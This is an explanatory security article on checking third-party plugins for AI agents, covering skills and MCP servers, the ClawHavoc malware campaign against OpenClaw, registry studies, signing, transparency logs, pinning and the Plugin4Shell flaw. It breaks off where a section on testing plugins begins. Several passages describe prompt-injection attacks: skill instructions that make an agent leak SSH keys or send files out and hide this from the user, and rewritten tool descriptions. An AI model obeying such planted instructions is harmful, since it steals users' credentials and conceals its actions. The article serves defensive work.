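# Verifying third-party plugins for AI agents, from installation to forensic investigation

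## What agent plugins are and how they cause harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. The software around the model is called the agent host. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which programmers use to write code, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, calendars and chat accounts. A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. Anyone can write one, and users mostly find them in registries, which are public catalogues similar to a phone's app store but often with far less checking. The two basic kinds are skills and MCP servers, and some plugins bundle both.

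Third-party plugins come from strangers but usually run with the access of the person who installed them. Besides scanning the download for malware, verification therefore has to cover the publisher's identity, the limits on what the plugin may do once it runs, and the records needed to reconstruct events if it causes harm.

### Skills, MCP servers and bundles

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which begins with a short header giving a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The AI company Anthropic introduced this format, the Agent Skills specification, in October 2025 and opened it to other vendors that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents that contains general instructions, a separate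 file on filling in forms, and a Python script that extracts the form fields.

The host loads a skill in stages to save room in the model's context (the text a model can process at one time). At startup, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message. When a request seems to match a description, the model runs a command to open that skill's SKILL.md, and the file's text then stays in the context alongside the user's messages. The model opens other files only if it needs them. It can also run a bundled script without reading it, so harmful code may run before any person or model has looked at it.

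An MCP server is a program that offers an agent callable tools, such as a database query or a web search. The Model Context Protocol (2026) defines the format of messages between the server and a client inside the host, and each side declares which features it supports. The host passes the tools' names and descriptions to the model. If the model picks a tool, the client sends a request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server's response goes back into the context. The Model Context Protocol project's release post of 28 July 2026 gives the example of calling a tool named "search" with the query "otters". That release removed the opening handshake between client and server, but a client can now send a separate discovery request to get a server's capabilities beforehand.

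An MCP server can be a local package that runs on the user's machine, or it can run remotely on someone else's. The operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time without any action by the user, as the security consultant Schneider points out. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, which at least gives them a chance to review it again.

A bundle packs skills together with the settings for MCP servers, so that one installation adds everything. It may also contain hooks, which are commands that the host runs at set events without any decision by the model. *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cites two registered vulnerabilities in Claude Code that attackers could exploit through hooks and settings files. When a user cloned and opened a malicious code repository, the attacker's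 commands ran before any dialog appeared. OWASP advises treating such configuration files as executable code.

### Why a plugin acts with the user's authority

On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls most file access by user account. The host runs under the user's account, and any script it starts inherits that account's permissions. So a script inside a weather skill can read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines, unless something outside the script stops it. The same is true of local MCP servers, which Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says "may execute any code". Attacks can also happen during installation. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal from within the Model Context Protocol project, warns that "one-click" installers can execute embedded commands without the user's review or consent.

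A remote server has no direct access to the disk. It receives what the model sends it and any account access the user has granted. Its descriptions and answers still enter the model's context.

An agent can access not only files but also the services it is logged in to. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, notes that a malicious skill can act through these authenticated sessions without a conventional exploit. If the skill sends an email this way, it looks to the mail provider as if the user sent it.

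The user's approval also gives little protection. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what people approve and what a skill does. The user accepts the whole skill based on its description, and the skill can then read files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. The paper cites a December 2025 demonstration in which the security team Cato CTRL built a skill called "GIF Creator" that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

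### Harm in text, in code and in both

Ordinary software packages also run with the user's full access, so a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, can steal the same keys. But an npm package's documentation has no effect unless a person reads and follows it, whereas a skill works through its documentation, which the model reads and acts on.

A plugin can therefore cause harm through text alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill that instructs the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its reply. The skill contains no suspicious code, and the keys leave through the conversation. Another of their examples, which they constructed to illustrate a pattern in 31 real skills, hides an instruction to send the project's files to an outside address before writing documentation, and to keep quiet about it. The instruction is in a comment that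 does not show when the document is displayed.

Code can also carry the harm, as in conventional malware. A combination of code and written instructions is harder to judge, because each can look innocent on its own. It is normal for an installer script to download and run a program, and for instructions to tell the reader to run the installer first. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how the surrounding task makes harmful steps look legitimate, with credential access passing for "authentication setup" and file collection for "context synchronization".

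In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 flaws in malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in code files. Many of the flaws in SKILL.md files must be shell commands written into the document, because fetching and running a remote script accounts for 159 flaws, while code files contain only about 54 flaws of any kind. The agent or the user still has to run these commands, and a scanner that reads only script files will miss them.

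### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented attack of this kind targeted OpenClaw in early 2026. The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw's official registry, ClawHub, let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish a skill. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

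Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reconstructs the attack. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, auto-updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation looked professional (Antiy found files of 500 to 700 lines, probably machine-written) and had a "Prerequisites" section that required users to install a helper program first. For Windows users, the documentation supplied a link to a ZIP archive and the password to open it. The password protection kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents.

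On a Mac the chain was longer:

1. The document sent the user to a code-sharing site, to copy a command into the terminal.
2. The command printed a harmless-looking installer address, then decoded a scrambled string and passed the result to the shell.
3. The decoded text fetched a second script from the attackers' server.
4. That script downloaded a program of 521 kilobytes, stripped the attributes by which macOS marks downloaded files for a security check, and started it.

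The program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It showed a fake dialog to obtain the user's system password and collected browser passwords, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It then sent all of this to the attackers. The attackers needed someone to follow the setup instructions, and people who use AI tools are accustomed to long ones. The attack did not exploit a flaw in OpenClaw.

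Six of the skills that Koi found worked differently. Three used a fake authentication tool. Two offered a search of the betting site Polymarket that seemed to work, but a line about 180 lines into the code made each search also open a connection through which the attacker could run commands on the victim's machine. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have passed these two. The sixth looked like a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's file of access keys to an outside address.

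OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded with a feature that hides a skill after more than three users report it, and ClawHub later added automated scanning. Unit 42 still found five unblocked malicious skills there between February and May. *MalSkills* (2026), a detection study from March that covered seven registries, confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks.

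### Why the published counts differ

Reports on ClawHavoc give totals that seem to contradict one another. Koi, Antiy and the blockchain security firm SlowMist each published a figure. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem* repeats SlowMist's figure, and BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning* dates it to 9 February.

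| Source | Date (2026) | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | Every skill listed on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages ever uploaded by 12 accounts, including those since removed |
| SlowMist, via Crowdfund Insider | 9 February | 472 | Skills covered by alerts to its clients; no total given |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | Continued scanning as the registry grew |

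Only Koi's numbers are complete enough to calculate the share of entries that were malicious, which was 11.9% in the first audit and less than 8% in the second. The share fell even though the number of malicious entries more than doubled. Antiy's total is larger because it includes past uploads. SlowMist's figure covers what one monitoring tool had caught, and BitDegree calls those entries "high-risk" rather than malicious.

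OWASP also gives the figure 1,184, but it is repeating Antiy's count, not independently confirming it. OWASP's claim that all these skills shared one server address cannot be right, because Antiy's samples include a Polymarket skill and the weather tool, and Koi traced both to other destinations.

These figures all count uploads, and the same malicious skill can be uploaded again under a new name or account. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an older snapshot of ClawHub, counts such duplicates separately. The number of distinct attacks is much smaller. In *MalSkillBench*'s sample of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% used the fake-prerequisite trick, which the study attributes to a few large campaigns.

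### Vulnerable is not malicious

A vulnerable plugin has a weakness that someone could exploit, while a malicious plugin is one its publisher meant to cause harm. The author can repair a vulnerable plugin, but a user who has run a malicious one has to assume that it stole every password within reach. Two large studies, both with Yi Liu as first author, covered the same two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which gather skills from public code repositories. One study measured vulnerable skills and the other measured malicious ones.

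To study vulnerabilities in skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 of them in December 2025. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English texts and skills whose repositories no longer existed, then analysed the remaining 31,132. They used a scanner to find suspicious patterns in code and instructions and a set of text classifiers to find manipulative or disguised content, then had a language model assess the 12,847 skills that either had flagged. They found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those analysed, though this percentage is sometimes reported as a share of all 42,447.

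To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool was right in 86.7% of the cases it flagged and found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Adjusted for these errors, the study's estimate of the share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%. The definition of "vulnerability" is a larger source of uncertainty, because it covers deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could merely enable harm, such as a dependency without a fixed version. According to the study, its detection method cannot reliably tell these apart.

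In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills to look for malicious ones. They flagged 4,287 as suspicious using pattern matching and, for the instructions, a language model. They then ran each suspect in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and monitored its files, system calls and network traffic. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 skills that did something noteworthy and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection. A single actor who impersonated known brands accounted for more than half of the 157.

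The researchers acknowledge that this figure is a minimum. When they rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed suspects, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. The same rate across all the unconfirmed suspects would add roughly 80 cases. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired within the one-minute run, and it is unknown what those would have done. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

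Even so, the two results together are a reason not to infer malice from scanner output alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of their skills, about 1,600. A month later, a study that observed the behaviour of three times as many skills from the same registries confirmed only a tenth of that number as malicious. Neither study covered ClawHub, where the share of malicious skills was far higher, probably because attackers could upload there directly and OpenClaw had suddenly become popular.

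OWASP's list covers both sides. It is a draft (version 0.5, June 2026) and works best as a checklist, because it lists types of risk but doesn't measure how often each occurs.

| Risk | Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | A publisher hides a harmful payload in a skill that looks legitimate |
| Supply chain compromise | Critical | An attacker gets in through a registry, a dependency or a hijacked account |
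| Over-privileged skills | High | A skill has more access than its task needs |
| Insecure metadata | High | The name or description misleads, for example by imitating a brand |
| Unsafe deserialization | High | Data in a skill's files can run as code when the host loads them |
| Weak isolation | High | Skill code runs without a container or sandbox around it |
| Update drift | Medium | The installed version moves away from the reviewed one |
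| Poor scanning | Medium | Scanners match known patterns and miss behaviour or meaning |
| No governance | Medium | An organisation keeps no inventory or audit of its skills |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | A skill moves to another host without a fresh check |

### Digests, signatures and manifests

Most of the countermeasures rely on a few basic tools, including the digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single byte yields a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. Koi published the digests of the ClawHavoc programs so that defenders could search their machines for those programs. However, Koi lists two Mac versions of the stealer with different digests, so a blocklist containing only one would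 miss the other. Because the harmful program came from the attackers' server, they could also replace it without changing the skill or its digest.

A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a digital signature over the file's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. This check doesn't identify the holder or establish that the code is safe. Identifying the holder requires a trustworthy link between the key and the publisher, which may come from a certificate or from a transparency log, a public record of signatures that anyone can audit. The Mac stealer in ClawHavoc had an "ad hoc" signature, meaning one made without a developer certificate, and its identifier was the random string "jhzhhfomng".

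A manifest is the file that lists a plugin's name, version, contents and requested permissions. For skills, the manifest is the header of SKILL.md. The Agent Skills specification requires this header to contain only a name and a description. It has no field for a digest or a signature, and a version number appears only as an example of optional extra data. An experimental field lists tools that are pre-approved for the skill, which can reduce how often the user has to consent. The programmer Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". Even a fuller manifest would contain only the publisher's own claims, and malicious publishers such as those behind ClawHavoc would have completed it too.

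These tools serve four stages in a plugin's life. At installation, the user or the host has to establish whether the plugin is the one somebody reviewed. Pinning, which fixes an installation to one reviewed version, depends on this check. At runtime, the plugin has to stay within the authority it received, and confirming its identity doesn't ensure that. The Polymarket skills, for example, had a back door in their published version. If something goes wrong, diagnosis has to identify the cause, which may be the plugin, the model, another plugin or the user's own request. Forensic investigation has to establish what happened and who was affected. When Antiy published its analysis, 60 malicious packages from one account were still online with 14,285 downloads between them, but download counts don't measure how many machines ran the commands.

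## Proving who published a plugin and which version is installed

A complete check of a new plugin's publisher and files has seven steps:

1. Resolve the plugin's name to a publisher and a download location.
2. Fetch the files without running any of them.
3. Compute the digest of the files.
4. Compare this digest with the pin, the value that someone recorded when reviewing the plugin.
5. Verify the signature, and confirm that the signer is the expected publisher.
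6. Confirm that a public transparency log contains the signature.
7. Check every dependency in the same way, and look up known vulnerabilities in it.

The host has to finish these checks before installation, because installing a package can run code in it, as npm automatically does with any "postinstall" script. They also have to be automatic. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Bloom that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies, usually without anyone reviewing them. Bloom based these figures on its own monitoring of dozens of organisations.

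### From a name to a publisher

A name identifies a publisher only if someone controls who may use it. For MCP servers, the official MCP Registry does this with namespaces. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can only register names that begin with io.github.alice/, such as io.github.alice/weather-server. The owner of example.com can register names that begin with com.example after proving control of the domain through a DNS record or over the web. The registry is still in preview, and the project warns that it may change the system or reset the data before the full release.

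The registry stores a description of each server, while the code stays in a package registry such as npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python. The description therefore contains a reference to a package, and a dishonest publisher could point it at someone else's. To prevent this, the registry looks for a matching statement in the package itself. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, lists what each type of package needs:

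| Type of server | What the registry looks for |
|---|---|
| npm package | The server's registry name in the package.json file |
| PyPI or NuGet package | A line with the server's registry name in the README |
| Container image | A label with the server's registry name |
| MCPB bundle (a local server packed into one file) | A SHA-256 digest in the registry entry |
| Remote server | An address on the publisher's verified domain |

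For npm, PyPI, NuGet and container images, the publisher must be able to change the package, which is reasonable evidence of control. An MCPB bundle's digest is weaker evidence, because anyone can compute the digest of a public file. The digest identifies the bundle's exact contents, but the registry doesn't check it against the file. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves that check to the client, so a client that skips it gets no benefit from the digest.

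To check the label on a container image, the registry has to contact the service that stores the image. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, versions of the registry's software before 1.7.9 accepted an entry without checking the label if that service replied that it had received too many requests. Any logged-in publisher could then attach their own server name to an image they didn't control. A registry should reject an entry if it can't complete the check.

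The name io.github.alice/weather-server proves at most that the publisher could log in to GitHub as alice. It doesn't prove who alice is, and an impostor can register a username that differs by one letter. The registry also doesn't scan the server's code, because the Model Context Protocol project leaves scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that build on the registry's entries.

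Another registry, mpak, does more of this work. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, publishers announce a new bundle through GitHub's automated build service. The registry then downloads the file, checks its SHA-256 digest, stores its own copy and starts a security scan. Each bundle links to a source repository and to the build that produced it.

### Computing the digest and comparing it with the pin

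A digest is computed over a sequence of bytes, so the host must turn a skill's folder into one sequence that is always the same for the same contents. It can compute a digest for each file, write the file paths and digests into a sorted list, and compute the digest of that list. Changing, adding, removing or renaming any file changes the final value. A tool that computes the digest of SKILL.md alone would not detect a replaced script.

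Git, the version control system behind most plugin repositories, also identifies each commit, or saved snapshot of a project, by a digest that depends on every file in the snapshot. Most repositories still use an older digest method, SHA-1, which gives 40 hexadecimal characters. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A malicious plugin author could similarly prepare a harmless and a harmful version that share a digest. Current versions of Git detect the known form of this attack, and adding a SHA-256 digest of the files avoids the problem.

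The pin must come from a source that the attacker can't change along with the files. A digest on the download page doesn't help if an intruder can edit the page. Teams often keep their pins in a lockfile, a list of exact versions and digests stored with their own code. Some marketplaces also put a pinned commit in each catalogue entry.

A matching digest covers only the skill's files, and a skill can tell the agent to fetch more instructions from the web. AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, built a test skill that did this and described it in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) follows the skill's traces on GitHub, including the pull request and its review. The skill passed every check, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then replaced the text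 behind the link. As in ClawHavoc, content outside the skill could change without affecting its digest. According to AIR itself, the skill reached 26,000 agents. A strict host would treat outside instructions as an unpinned dependency and either refuse to load them or require a digest for them.

### Plugin4Shell, a missing comparison

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) had never checked whether they received the plugin commit they requested. All four let a marketplace pin a plugin to a commit, but they installed whatever files Git returned. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would install that code and still show the reviewed commit as the installed version.

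Pinning is supposed to protect users if a repository's owner turns malicious or an intruder takes over the repository, and the flaw removed that protection. It also affected plugins that were already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent repeated the faulty step without any action by the user.

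According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code. After Git writes the files to disk, the agent checks which commit is there and aborts if it doesn't match the pinned one. AIR argues that the agent has to make this check. A marketplace could accept only code-hosting services that block one form of the attack, but that would exclude services the agents officially support and still leave Gemini CLI exposed.

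The vendors responded differently. The following table combines AIR's account with the checks that Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) made on 27 September:

| Agent | Latest reported status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, contains the fix | Anthropic confirmed this to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 contains the fix | OpenAI's changelog lists the change, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
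| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found no relevant changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the product |

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, said its platform blocks the repository setup that the attack on Copilot requires. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' reply that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts. GitHub's answer therefore applies to only some Copilot users.

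Google refers users of Gemini CLI to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security writes that Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the attack relies on. The flaw can't occur there, but users who want to stay on a reviewed version need another way to do so.

AIR has a commercial interest in the story, since it also sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were safe. OpenAI's changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", independently supports the central claim. Administrators may still have missed the flaw. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that it had no CVE number, the identifier most vulnerability scanners use, and that none of the four vendors had published an advisory.

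### Signatures and the identity of the signer

If an organisation installing a plugin for the first time has no pin from an earlier review, it has to rely on the publisher's signature.

In the simplest arrangement, the publisher keeps one private key for years and users keep a list of keys they trust. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* documents such a scheme for MCP servers. Each server comes with a signed manifest that contains its name, its version and a fingerprint of the publisher's key. The manifest also has a field for a digest of the content, which appears to be optional. If the publisher leaves it out, the signature covers the name and version but not the code. The user can choose whether a failed check blocks the server or only produces a warning.

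Long-lived keys are a burden, because a publisher can lose one or a thief can copy it. Sigstore, an open-source project that several package registries use, replaces them with short-lived keys tied to an account:

1. The publisher's signing tool creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub or Google. An automated build uses an identity token from its build service instead.
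3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to that account or build. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the plugin's digest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The tool throws the private key away.

A host that installs the plugin months later checks the signature against the files and the certificate against Sigstore's own keys. It also needs a trusted timestamp showing that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Finally, it compares the account in the certificate with the publisher's expected account. This comparison is essential because anyone with a login, including an attacker, can get a valid certificate for their own account and sign a plugin that passes the other checks.

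If all the Sigstore checks succeed, they prove that someone in control of the named account signed exactly these bytes at about the recorded time. That person may not be the account's owner, and signed code can still be hostile and need confinement.

### What a transparency log adds

If a thief signs a malicious release with a publisher's account, the publisher may never see it. When hosts require every release to be in a public transparency log, the thief has to add the malicious release to the log, and a publisher who monitors the log can notice it.

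The log's operator must be able to prove that the log contains an entry without sending the whole log to every user. The operator therefore arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from digests. The operator computes a digest for every entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and computes a new digest for each pair. The operator repeats this until only one digest, the root, remains, and then signs the root together with the number of entries.

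In a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the operator halves the row of digests 20 times to reach the root. An inclusion proof for one entry contains the neighbouring digest from each of these 20 levels. The host computes the digest of its own entry, joins it with the first neighbour in the correct order and computes the digest of the pair. It then joins the result with the next neighbour in the same way, and after 20 rounds it should arrive at the signed root. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, while the digests of all the entries would take up more than 33 million bytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

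The host can also request a consistency proof, a similar list of digests showing that the newer log still contains all the older entries, unchanged and in the same order. An operator who had deleted an entry could not produce this proof for anyone who had kept an earlier root.

A dishonest operator could still maintain two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the publisher and the other to the user. To detect this, users need to compare roots, or independent witnesses need to sign the roots they have seen. A log also helps against a bad release only if someone monitors it. Malware can have a valid proof of inclusion too, and a small publisher without alerts is unlikely to read through a million entries.

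### How the files came from the source

Reviewers usually read source code in a repository, but users of an MCP server often install a finished package, which can differ from that source. Someone may have changed the package after the build, or built it on a compromised computer. The publisher's signature doesn't rule this out, because the publisher may have signed the package without knowing it had been altered.

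A provenance attestation connects a package to its source by recording the digest of the finished file, the repository and commit it came from, and the identity of the service that built it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines how much trust such an attestation deserves. Its first build level requires only that provenance exists. At the second level, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts.

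Verifying level-three SLSA provenance gives a host good evidence that a particular service built the file from a particular commit, but no evidence about the quality of the code in that commit. If an author puts a back door into the source, as in the Polymarket skills from ClawHavoc, the provenance will record where the back door came from without flagging it. Build provenance also adds little for a skill that consists of text and scripts, since there is nothing to build and the commit identifier already covers the files that the user receives.

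In-toto is an older and more general framework that covers the whole chain of production. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as review, build and packaging, and the keys allowed to sign for each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the digests of its input and output files. The verifier then checks that each record was signed with an allowed key and that the files leaving one step are the same files that enter the next. SLSA provenance normally uses in-toto's format for signed statements.

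Verifying a plugin's in-toto records proves that the authorised keys signed for every step and that nobody swapped the files between steps. It doesn't prove that a step achieved anything. For example, a reviewer who approves a plugin without reading it produces the same valid record as one who reads it carefully.

npm displays provenance for packages that use its "trusted publishing" feature, and a flaw in this feature shows why the user has to read what the provenance contains. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may release a package, and the repository's automated workflow then gets a temporary permission for each release. As Help Net Security reports, npm identified the repository only by its name. If the maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted it, the old name could become free, and a stranger who registered that name could publish new versions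 of the package.

Bloom demonstrated the takeover on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 others that were exposed, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. A malicious release would have carried valid provenance because GitHub would have built it from the repository named in the record, which was the attacker's. Users could have detected the attack by comparing that name with the project's current repository, but not by checking only for a valid attestation. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

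GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether the fix also applies to configurations that maintainers had already used. Bloom says that npm's connection to GitLab, a competing code host, has the same weakness.

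### Dependencies and bills of materials

Pinning a plugin doesn't automatically pin the other software it loads. If an MCP server requires "version 2 or later" of a library, two people who install the same server a month apart can get different code. Local servers are often configured to start through a tool that downloads a package by name, and the tool may fetch the latest release if no version number is given. Red Hat (2026) warns of a similar weakness in build systems, where a project that refers to someone else's GitHub Action (a reusable build step) by branch name runs whatever is on that branch at the time of each build.

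The remedy is a lockfile that records a digest for every dependency, direct or indirect. The host can then repeat the earlier comparison for each package. It can also check signatures and provenance where packages have them.

A bill of materials records the same inventory in a format other tools can read. The two main formats are SPDX, which comes from the Linux Foundation and started as a way to record software licences, and CycloneDX, which OWASP developed with a focus on security. Both can record each component's name, version, supplier, licence, digest and dependencies. CycloneDX can also list outside services, such as a plugin's remote servers. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a library, an organisation can search its bills of materials for that library instead of opening every plugin.

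Neither format proves that the inventory is correct. A signature on the inventory identifies the person or tool that made it, and comparing the recorded digests with the installed files can expose wrong entries. Missing entries are harder to find. Tools that generate inventories mostly read package files, so they can overlook a component that a script downloads at runtime. They are even less likely to find one that the agent installs by following prose instructions in SKILL.md. ClawHavoc's "prerequisites" worked this way, and an inventory built from the skills' package files would not have included them.

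### Remote servers can't be pinned by digest

A remote MCP server's code never reaches the user's machine, so the host can't compute a digest of it. The server's operator could publish the source code and a digest, but the host couldn't tell whether the server was running that code. The operator could change the running code between two requests, or run different versions for different customers. An encrypted web connection only proves that the answers come from the right domain. As Red Hat puts it, a plugin that pins a server's address "trusts an endpoint on someone else's terms". With hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the code it is running. This could help the host check what the server runs, but few users can rely on it today.

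The host can, however, pin the list of tools that the server sends. It requests the list, puts each tool's name, description and parameters into a standard order, and computes a digest of the result. The standard order prevents false alarms when the server sends the same information in a different sequence. The host stores the digest when the user approves the server and compares it with a new digest each time the server sends the list again.

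Suppose a user has approved a server with a tool called "search". If the operator later adds an instruction to the tool's description to include the user's recent messages in every query, the digest changes, and the host can block the tool until someone has read the new text. The digest also changes if the operator adds a tool or parameter. Catching these changes early matters because a new description can alter the agent's behaviour before the agent calls any tool.

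The digest stays the same if the operator leaves the description alone but starts selling the search queries, or if the server begins to return search results with hidden instructions. The host has to deal with these cases at runtime, by limiting what the agent sends and treating the answers as untrusted.

The result also depends on what goes into the digest. According to its PyPI page, the open-source scanner mcpradar detects changed servers through a SHA-256 digest of their tool names. That digest alone would catch a renamed or added tool but miss a rewritten description. The scanner also compares stored snapshots of a server and sorts the differences into cosmetic, behavioural and security-related changes.

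### Updates

Every update replaces reviewed code with code that may not have been reviewed. The safest response is to treat the update as a new installation, which means pinning the new version and comparing its files, permissions and tool descriptions with the old ones. But users who postpone every update keep known vulnerabilities for longer.

An attacker may also want to prevent an update. The signature on an old, vulnerable version remains valid after the publisher has released a repair, so somebody who controls a download server can keep offering the old version. The Update Framework, or TUF, addresses this by signing statements about which release is current. It divides the work among four roles:

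- The root role lists the keys that are valid for all the roles.
- The targets role lists the available files with their digests.
- The snapshot role records the current version of those lists.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement that points to the latest snapshot.

A client starts with a trusted copy of the root file. At each update, it downloads the timestamp and stops if the timestamp has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it saw. It then checks the snapshot, the list of files and finally the digest of the file it wants. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide new releases, and the version numbers prevent a return to an older state. A registry can also require several signatures for important changes, for example from three of five root keys, so that one stolen key isn't enough to authorize them.

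TUF proves that the file is on a current list signed with the registry's authorised keys, provided that an attacker hasn't stolen enough of those keys to forge the list. It doesn't prove that the registry was right to list the file.

Companies can also wait before installing a new release, which gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious. GitHub's new firewall for npm packages can block releases until a waiting period set by the company has passed, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026). The firewall takes the release date from the package's metadata, so it depends on the registry to record the date correctly. Waiting also delays urgent fixes unless the company makes an exception for them, and it won't stop an attacker who keeps the malicious code inactive until the period is over.

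### New owners and hijacked accounts

A plugin's reputation was earned by the people who built it, but somebody else can take over its name. The author may sell the project, hand it to a volunteer or abandon it. An attacker can also publish a plugin that looks honest and change it later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a credential-theft campaign that did this on the skills.sh registry.

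AIR claims that takeovers of existing skills are already common. In research it calls SkillJacking, the company says it found 925 skills in active use whose repositories somebody had taken over from the original maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. Both numbers, like the figure for the test skill, come from AIR itself, which sells protection against such attacks. The npm flaw is separate evidence that abandoned repository names are a real weakness, though Bloom counted packages that were open to takeover, while AIR counted skills that it says had been hijacked.

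Hosts and registries can reduce this risk by recording the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each account and repository, in addition to the name. The number stays the same after a name change, and a stranger who registers the old name gets a different one. If the number linked to a name changes, the host should stop automatic updates and ask for a new review. However, the number can stay the same after a sale if the seller gives the buyer the password to the old account. No technical check will detect such a sale, so the registry would have to require publishers to report it.

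Hijacking a maintainer's account is worse than taking over an abandoned name because the attacker gains the correct identity, so all the signatures and provenance can match what the user expects. A pin still protects users who stay on the old version if the host checks the files against it, but those users have no reason to distrust the next release.

An intruder may also destroy the material that others need for verification. Pillar Security describes an attack on an open-source project with about 32,000 GitHub stars. The attacker obtained an access token through a badly configured build system. In less than 45 minutes, the attacker deleted 97 releases along with their digests and bills of materials, and published a malicious code editor extension on a separate marketplace. The extension tried to use victims' coding agents to collect sensitive information. After the deletions, users could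 check their copies of the project only if they had saved the digests elsewhere, such as in their own lockfiles.

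## Testing what a plugin does before it is installed

A plugin can pass every check on its publisher and version and still steal passwords. To find out what it does, a registry, a company's security team or the agent host has to test it. There are four main kinds of test:

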